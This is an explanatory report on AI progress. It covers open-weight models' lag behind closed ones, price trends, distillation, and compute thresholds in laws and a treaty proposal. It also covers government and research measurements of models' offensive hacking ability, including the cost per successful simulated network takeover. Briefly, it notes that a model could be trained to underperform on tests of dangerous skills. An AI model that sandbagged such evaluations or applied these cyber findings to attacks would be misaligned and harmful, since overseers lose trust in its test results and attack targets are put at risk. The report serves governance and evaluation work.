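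Epoch AI set aside 8.6 of the 29.8 gibibytes of memory on an RTX 5090 graphics card (a gibibyte is slightly larger than a gigabyte). Of this, 6.6 was for the cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text it has read and written so far, and 2 was for overhead. The remaining memory holds roughly 40 billion parameters at about half a byte each. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best models under this limit and another to the best models of any size, and averaged the distance between the two lines.

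Small models lagged the frontier by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, and by 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. These three figures are close partly because the index includes both tests. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the lag was 12.4 months. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer.

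Long tasks are harder to fit on one graphics card. Epoch AI assumed about 8,000 tokens of text, but reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and at that length the cache takes up about 15 gibibytes of memory. Under Epoch AI's other assumptions, that leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. A model that works through a long series of steps on a computer would have the same problem.

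The 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months may also be out of date, since the largest open-weight models have grown much faster than the memory of gaming cards. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model as good as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already 3.4 months behind the closed models by yaroslavvb's count, so the full lag from the closed models to a single gaming card would be about 21 months, though this relies on one practitioner's forecast.

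### The price of running a model

Estimates of how fast the price falls at fixed performance also differ. *The Price of Progress*, cited earlier, found a fall of 5× to 10× a year, while Epoch AI's median across tasks was 50× a year. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI used the price per token, while *The Price of Progress* used the price of running a whole benchmark. Newer models generate more text before they answer, and Epoch AI reports that average output length has been growing by 2.2× a year for ordinary models and 5× for reasoning models. If the price per token falls by 50× but outputs become 5× longer, the price of an answer falls by only 10×.

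The rate at which prices fall also depends on the period and task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell unequally across tasks. It gives a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, which implies only that prices fell by at least 3× a year. Mozilla also gives a figure of 50×, but this is the maximum drop over three years, equivalent to 3.7× a year. It matches the prices in Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, for models about as good as GPT-4, which fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens.

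Zhu found in August 2026 that the price per task can trend up or down depending on the period chosen. It could trend up if the period starts just before reasoning models became common, because longer answers would outweigh cheaper tokens. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they can fall without any gain in efficiency.

For someone who wants a model to do a particular job, the price per completed task is the better guide, so the estimate that prices fall 5× to 10× a year is more useful than the 50× estimate. Switching to an open-weight model can save a similar amount immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, at less than a fifth of the cost per test.

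### Distillation and access to the frontier

Open-weight developers may follow so closely partly because they distil the models they are trying to match. Distillation is routine when the teacher model is also open. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, small enough to run on an RTX 5090. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from four months earlier.

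Evidence of distillation from closed models comes mainly from accusers. Besides Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts, described earlier, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A joint advisory from three US security agencies in September 2026 details the same allegation. Mozilla's report calls the claim "asserted, and unshown". Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5's outputs could have affected only the last stages of training, though Moonshot might have used older Claude models for longer.

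The Decoder points to indirect evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 is much further behind on offensive cyber tasks than on general tests, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of that kind, so a dataset copied from Claude would contain few examples. This gap fits distillation, but it could also arise if the developer spent less on cyber training or tuned the model to popular benchmarks. Distillation of closed models probably contributes to the short lag, but how much is unknown.

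If followers catch up largely by training on the leading model's outputs, the lag depends on when they get access to that model. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and followers need another four months to collect outputs, train and publish. Comparing release dates gives a lag of four months, but followers match the capability ten months after the developer first had it. Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, so its estimate may be too low. A developer could lengthen the lag for followers who rely on its model's outputs by releasing later, vetting customers or blocking particular kinds of output. Filters would delay the blocked skills most, which is consistent with the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI finds for cyber capabilities.

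These controls would slow only developers who depend on copying. A developer with enough chips and skilled staff can train a model on hacking exercises without any outputs from a closed model. The controls also lose most of their effect once an open-weight model has the skill, because other developers can then distil from it without permission.

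## Compute thresholds in law and treaty proposals

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. Setting one requires estimating how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model with that year's methods. That estimate goes out of date in two ways. As training requirements fall, dangerous models may need less compute than the threshold. Meanwhile, bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more models above it each year, including many that turn out to be harmless.

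| Law | Training compute (FLOP) | Other tests | Who can change the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | $10^{25}$ | The European Commission can add models below the line | European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | $10^{26}$ | Compute cost above \$100 million | A new state division | Vetoed |
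| California's SB 53, 2025 | $10^{26}$ | Revenue above \$500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | $10^{26}$ | Revenue above \$500 million | Legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### How the numbers have aged

The 2023 executive order required companies to tell the US government about planned models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, how they protected those models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this threshold was roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4, so the order was written for future models. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the threshold up to date, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

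In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially above $10^{26}$ FLOP (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A year later there was at least one, Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimate of its chip-hours implies $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at 25% utilisation, and more than $10^{26}$ at any utilisation above about 11%. Many frontier developers keep their training compute secret, so nobody has a reliable count of the models above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

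Suppose that dangerous capabilities did start at $10^{26}$ FLOP with the methods of October 2023. If the requirement fell 3× a year, the same capabilities would take $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP three years later, and at 10× a year they would take $10^{23}$. Either way, a model with those capabilities would now be below every general threshold in the table.

The EU set its threshold lower, at $10^{25}$, which covered existing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler named four models above $10^{25}$ and thought there might be a handful more. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified over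 30 such models.

The Commission can amend the threshold, but the Act gives no formula for updating it automatically. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the threshold as static and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to monitor the leading developers, as the Act's definition implies, but the threshold should fall over time if the aim is to identify models that reach a fixed level of danger.

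Heim and Koessler give more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower a compute threshold. Their reasons to raise it are evidence that models of a given size are safe and the growing burden on small developers as compute gets cheaper. A single threshold can't track both frontier models and a fixed level of dangerous capability for long, because the compute used to train frontier models is rising while the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling.

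California and New York adopted the executive order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. California's SB 53 counts compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions. This advice doesn't change the law, so the threshold could stay the same for years. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the threshold directly.

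### Models of biology

The executive order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was $10^{23}$ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. A training run of that size costs about \$220,000 at the prices used earlier. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Some take far less, such as AlphaFold, which took $10^{20}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the biological threshold.

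In July 2024, Heim and Koessler cited an estimate that one model had crossed the biological threshold. A later example is Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model with 40 billion parameters, trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. At six FLOP per parameter per letter, training it took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is 20 times the biological threshold and a fifth of the EU's general one. The AI Act's compute threshold alone would therefore not have covered it.

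A lower threshold may not be the right fix. Compute thresholds make sense only where more compute reliably means more capability, and Heim and Koessler say that researchers haven't established this for biological tools, where data quality matters much more. Evo 2's developers, for instance, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, a precaution that has no effect on a FLOP count. It would also be hard to define which models the lower threshold covers, since a regulator would have to verify how much of a model's training data was biological and decide how to treat mixtures.

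A compute threshold low enough to catch every worrying tool would also cover much ordinary research. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that setting, the model generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. These were only predictions, and someone would still have had to make the molecules. But the danger came from changing the model's objective, which took very little compute.

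### The critics and the filter defence

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether a model's risk changes at a particular amount of compute. Hooker led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere at the time, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) likewise argues that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, but the loopholes in compute thresholds exist regardless.

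Distillation is the most obvious of them. The three small Apertus models described earlier took $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in total, less than 1/200 of the EU threshold. The AI Act counts compute spent on generating synthetic data, but apparently not the compute used to train the teacher. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than \$5 million. The cheapest distillation described earlier took 622 chip-hours and cost about \$1,200.

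Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward a threshold, leaving out fine-tuning and other post-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, and that downstream developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. To account for its effects, they would lower the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten. The argument that post-training is small has weakened since 2024, because some developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. The AI Act and SB 53 both count post-training compute, which now seems the better choice, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that people still disagree about this and about whether to count inference compute.

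None of the laws in the table counts inference compute, even though a model that reasons for longer can do more with the same training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives training compute of about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both are open-weight reasoning models that were close to the frontier in 2025, yet they fall below the EU threshold, while Inflection-2, a much weaker model from 2023, is above it.

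Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so compute is only a very crude measure of risk. They would therefore use a threshold only to first select models for closer study, and the results of that study would determine which safeguards each model needs. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before doing a full risk assessment. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system.

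The main advantage of compute is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they can protect a model from theft while it is being trained. Compute is also easy to measure, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the code or data. Heim and Koessler criticize Hooker for overlooking the use of thresholds as an initial filter, which they say is how actual laws mostly use them. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

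This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, but it is less convincing about the dangerous models they miss. A model below the threshold doesn't get the closer study that would reveal the danger. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only after noticing it, and by then an open-weight model may already be on thousands of computers. Thresholds are therefore better suited to finding the first model with a dangerous capability, which probably comes from a very large training run, than to finding later models that match it with less compute.

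### Cost, revenue and tested capability

SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold, and would have covered only models whose training compute cost more than \$100 million. The cost threshold would have spared small developers as chips got cheaper, but it would have made coverage depend on how the cost was calculated. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs \$70 million, which would have made it exempt, while the assumptions used earlier give \$220 million, which is above the cost threshold.

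A revenue test, as in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, is easier to check and stays meaningful as algorithms improve. It puts the heaviest duties on the companies best able to afford them. But a new company or a foreign laboratory with little revenue can train a model just as capable as a large company's. Regulators also can't use revenue to tell which of a company's models needs attention.

Some people have proposed defining thresholds in effective compute, for example as $10^{25}$ FLOP at 2023 algorithmic efficiency. The limit on actual compute would then fall automatically as algorithms improve. But regulators would need an agreed measure of algorithmic progress, and none exists. By 2026 the limit would be $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP if efficiency improves 3× a year and $10^{22}$ FLOP if it improves 10× a year, and a developer could reasonably argue for either.

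Capability tests measure what people care about more directly than compute does, and several developers' safety policies rely on them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why they haven't replaced compute in law. There is no standard method, small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Testers can show that a model has a capability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. The tests also come after training, when someone could already steal the model. They are therefore more useful as a second check on models that exceed a compute threshold than as a replacement for the threshold.

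### A treaty that bans large training runs

A threshold matters more in a treaty that bans everything above it. An early draft of such a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with states meeting at least once a year to review the cap. If training requirements fall by 3× to 10× a year, a cap that was right at one meeting would be 3 to 10 times too high by the next one a year later.

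Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have written a much more detailed proposal. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, which they think could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. The main limits are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP.
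- Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP need no approval.
- Developers may not use more than $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

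The ban would have applied to the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. A run of that size costs only about \$2.2 million at the prices used earlier. Scher and colleagues admit nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. They chose a level that they believe is safe with 2025 algorithms and that leaves some margin for progress. The weights of many models above that level are already public, so the treaty would let people keep using them and would limit only how much anyone could improve them.

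The limit on cluster size is meant to make secret violations slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week for $10^{22}$ FLOP, assuming the chips run at their full theoretical speed. At the 25% utilisation used earlier, it would take a month, and $10^{24}$ FLOP would take eight years. This protection weakens if algorithms keep improving. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would then need to match what a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP achieves on the day of signing.

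| Years after signing | Requirement falls 3× a year | Requirement falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 years | 8 years |
| 1 | 2.7 years | 10 months |
| 2 | 11 months | 1 month |
| 3 | 3.6 months | 3 days |

These times assume that the same improvements work on a small cluster and that memory isn't a problem. By the proposal's own estimate, matching a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP isn't dangerous, so the table shows how fast the safety margin shrinks, not when a small cluster could train a dangerous model. The treaty would let the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. But each cut brings more and smaller clusters under inspection, and eventually home computers, as in the consumer-card projection. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think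 it would be wrong to try.

Narrow biological tools would remain largely outside the treaty. A training run the size of AlphaFold's uses a hundredth of the compute at which the treaty starts to require approval, and the proposal deliberately exempts safe, specialised uses such as medicine. The treaty would therefore do more to stop a general model that can guide a novice than a specialised tool that helps an expert.

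### Why they would restrict research too

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. They call such a ban "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the cap meaningful. Besides steady progress in algorithms, they cite the risk of a single invention that, like the transformer, matches years of such progress and might come with little warning. They also note that a different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap would matter.

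The training experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether the ban is necessary. The largest past gains depended on big runs, which a cap would prevent. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and the treaty would let anyone own 16 without monitoring. A cap by itself would probably slow progress without stopping it, and the table shows that even progress of 3× a year is too fast for a treaty meant to last decades.

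To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a co-author of the treaty proposal, warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research programmes. Tracking human researchers also achieves little once AI systems can do the research themselves.

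Barnett also considers distributed training, in which many small clusters in different places train the same model. Ten hidden clusters could in principle cut the times in the table to a tenth. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, though a competent group might disguise its traffic.

The paper's main argument for acting early is that some losses are permanent. Governments can repair a breakdown in trust or reduce the political influence of AI companies, but they can't erase knowledge of a better algorithm. They also can't be sure of getting rid of a dangerous model, because training leaves copies of the parameters on many chips and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model has been trained, inspectors would also have to monitor the much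 smaller clusters that can run models.

### Feasibility and cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, giving up America's technological lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that an uncontrolled race could concentrate far more power in a few hands, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, or who worries mainly about hackers and biological weapons, could reasonably find the drawbacks too great. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency measures.

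The technology for verifying compliance isn't ready either. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. One estimate in the review is that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training in a data centre with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Until better tools exist, the treaty would depend on inspectors with physical access to the chips. Ansari adds that existing laws rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

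An economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests that an agreement to pause AI development becomes harder to enforce over time if the countries' stocks of chips keep growing. In the model, if the country that is behind cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months because it has more chips. This leaves the leader less time to catch the violation and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling the price makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

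Gan chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last. But the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a treaty should limit the growth of computing capacity as well as its use. Scher and colleagues' proposal would track new chips without halting their production. They recognise that a country that broke the agreement could then move quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the chips and their supply chain were gone. They chose to keep the chips in their proposal so that people could go on using existing AI.

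Barnett recommends steps governments could take now at relatively little cost, without deciding whether they will ever want a ban. These include finding out where the chips are, building location tracking into new ones, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and renting computing power to small customers through the cloud instead of selling them chips. These measures would also help enforce ordinary thresholds like the EU's. They wouldn't slow algorithmic progress, which Barnett classes as almost impossible to reverse.

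## Cyber tests: the skill and money an attack needs

Hacking tests measure danger much more directly than training compute does. Testers give a model a practice target and record whether it breaks in without human help and what the attempt costs. They can then compare the result with the experience or time a person would need.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a single task, such as finding and exploiting one flaw in a self-contained target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades such tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses 70 of them. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 are for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years,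 and eight are for experts with more than ten. A model that solves the expert tasks can supply skill that takes a person a decade to acquire, at least for that kind of task.

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Over that many steps, a small difference in how reliably a model completes each one makes a large difference in how often it completes the range. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the range in one attempt out of ten would fail about 7% of steps, while one that completed it in six out of ten would fail 1.6%.

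Time horizons combine the results of many single tasks into one number. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its success rate. A common choice is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours has an 80% horizon of only 48 minutes, so horizons at different success rates aren't comparable. Doubling times are, as long as $\beta$ doesn't change much between models.

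AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in its suite. The 16 minutes is how long an expert would take, and a model can be much faster. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task that AISI thinks could take an expert 12 hours.

### How fast the horizons have grown

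Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, has published the longest series of horizon measurements for hacking. It used seven existing benchmarks and assembled a set of 291 tasks, and ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 452*). The 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is between eight and nine doublings in seven years, or one every 9.8 months. For models released since 2024, Lyptus found a doubling every 5.7 months, or a little over fourfold a year. The two best models it tested, GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.2, were above both trend lines.

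The estimated doubling time is more trustworthy than the estimated horizon. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) recounts a similar study from June 2025, which found a doubling time of about five months but a 50% horizon of only six minutes. Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, which models are very unlikely to have managed in the eight months between the two sets of models. Differences between the tests probably account for much of the jump. Peters used five benchmarks and single-shot evaluations, which he lists as a limitation.

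In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it cut that to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later came out well above both trends. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, four doublings give a horizon of just over four hours. That takes 32 months under the November estimate and 19 under the February one, so anyone who relied on the November estimate would have expected an extra year to prepare.

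AISI hasn't given a figure for the newest rate because its tests are no longer hard enough. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt and Mythos Preview solved all six, so AISI can't tell from the data where either model starts to fail. AISI also has few expert timings for its longest tasks. It timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

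The February estimate is more robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The two estimates use a similar method and many of the same models, so they aren't fully independent, but a doubling time of four to six months now fits most of the evidence. At that pace, the horizon grows four- to eightfold in a year.

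A cruder measure from the security company Forescout shows a similar trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that in 2025, 55% of models failed Forescout's basic vulnerability research tasks and 93% failed to develop a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). In 2026, every model passed the research tasks and half developed a working exploit.

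### Tokens in place of skill

All of these horizons depend on how much text the model may read and write on each task. AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without one, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the resulting horizons understate what these models can do.

Lyptus measured how much a bigger budget helps. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. With ten million, it had one of 10.5 hours. The horizon grew by a factor of 3.4, so at one doubling every 5.7 months, the larger budget was worth

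$$5.7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of progress in models. Someone who wants a more capable attacker can therefore wait ten months for a better model or pay now for five times as much inference. The second option is cheap. At the rate AISI gives for Claude Opus 4.6, about \$85 per 100 million tokens, ten million tokens cost \$8.50, far less than a professional would charge for ten hours' work. (GPT-5.3 Codex has different prices, but they would have to be very different to change the conclusion.)

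Ten months is probably too high an estimate for the effect of the budget alone. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. A second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, and rerunning only failures can never lower the score. This hardly matters to an attacker, though, who can also pay for a second attempt.

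Extra tokens can't supply a skill that the model lacks altogether. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model had lost track of a long plan. AISI does expect recent closed models to keep making progress beyond the 100 million tokens it allows for each run, and finds that they gain the most from larger budgets. So paying for more attempts with a weak model mostly repeats the same failures, but as models improve, the same amount of money can replace more of the skill an attacker needs.

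The software around the model, called a harness, also matters. In *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, told SC Media that his firm's tests showed larger differences between a bare prompt and a model in a well-designed harness than between one model and another. Building a good harness takes expertise, but once it is built, anyone who gets a copy can use it.

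### How far open-weight models trail on cyber

Controls on closed models protect targets only until an open-weight model is as capable, and AISI's July 2026 study measured how long this takes. AISI gave two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the range, it averaged each model's progress over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. It then looked for the closed models that had done about as well.

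AISI estimates that the open-weight models trail by four to seven months overall, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The table breaks that estimate into its parts and adds two others.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 single tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
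| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 single tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | GLM-5 | Time horizon | Not given | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

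A lag of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. Both open-weight models were further behind on the range than on single tasks, as one would expect if unreliability matters more over a long chain of steps. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. But an attack on a company is more like the range than a single task, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

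Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models is longer than AISI's, mostly because the two measure it differently. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. They count back from late October, which gives a lag of six to seven months, whereas AISI counts from one release to the other. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so AISI's method would give four or five months. Both estimates are similar to the general-capability lags described earlier.

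In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's scores suggest that GLM-5.3 came close, with 160 points to Mythos Preview's 165. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, had more mixed results. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs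 web code, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

However, K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after the release of GPT-5.5, which completed it in three of ten. The lag is therefore short if measured by when an open-weight model first succeeds, but longer if measured by when one succeeds reliably. Ten attempts are too few to establish K3's reliability, since its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

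UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, which an ordinary customer can't do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and V4-Pro's occasional refusals barely slowed AISI's tests. A criminal without special access may get more use from a model that completes half of an attack without refusing than from a much more capable model that refuses to start.

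### The price of an attempt

AISI also compared costs, at the prices that each developer advertises.

| Model | One range run of 100 million tokens | One task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About \$85 | \$15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | \$46 | \$6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About \$85 | \$12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | \$1.19 | \$0.28 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because both models in each pair did the same work. Opus 4.6 cost about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro. Opus 4.5's range run cost 71 times as much as V4-Pro's, but Opus 4.5 got further. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so these figures aren't what it paid, and someone who rents chips to keep the work private would pay a different amount.

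For an attacker, the cost of a success matters more than the cost of a run. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost per success is $c/p$. K3 took over the whole simulated network in one run out of ten, so a success would cost about \$850 if each run cost \$85, as with Opus, or \$460 if each cost \$46, as with GLM-5.2. A criminal group could easily afford either. V4-Pro costs only \$1.19 per run, but it never succeeded, so its cost per success can't be calculated. An attacker could buy 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but this would be a good deal only if V4-Pro's failures were partly bad luck.

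### Exploiting Firefox before the fix arrives

Benchmarks use practice targets or old flaws, but Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used current software in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. A published security fix takes time to reach users, and during this patch gap an attacker may learn about the flaw from the fix. The researchers tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in Mozilla's Firefox browser. They designed the experiment to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and gave the model only information that was public when each version came out.

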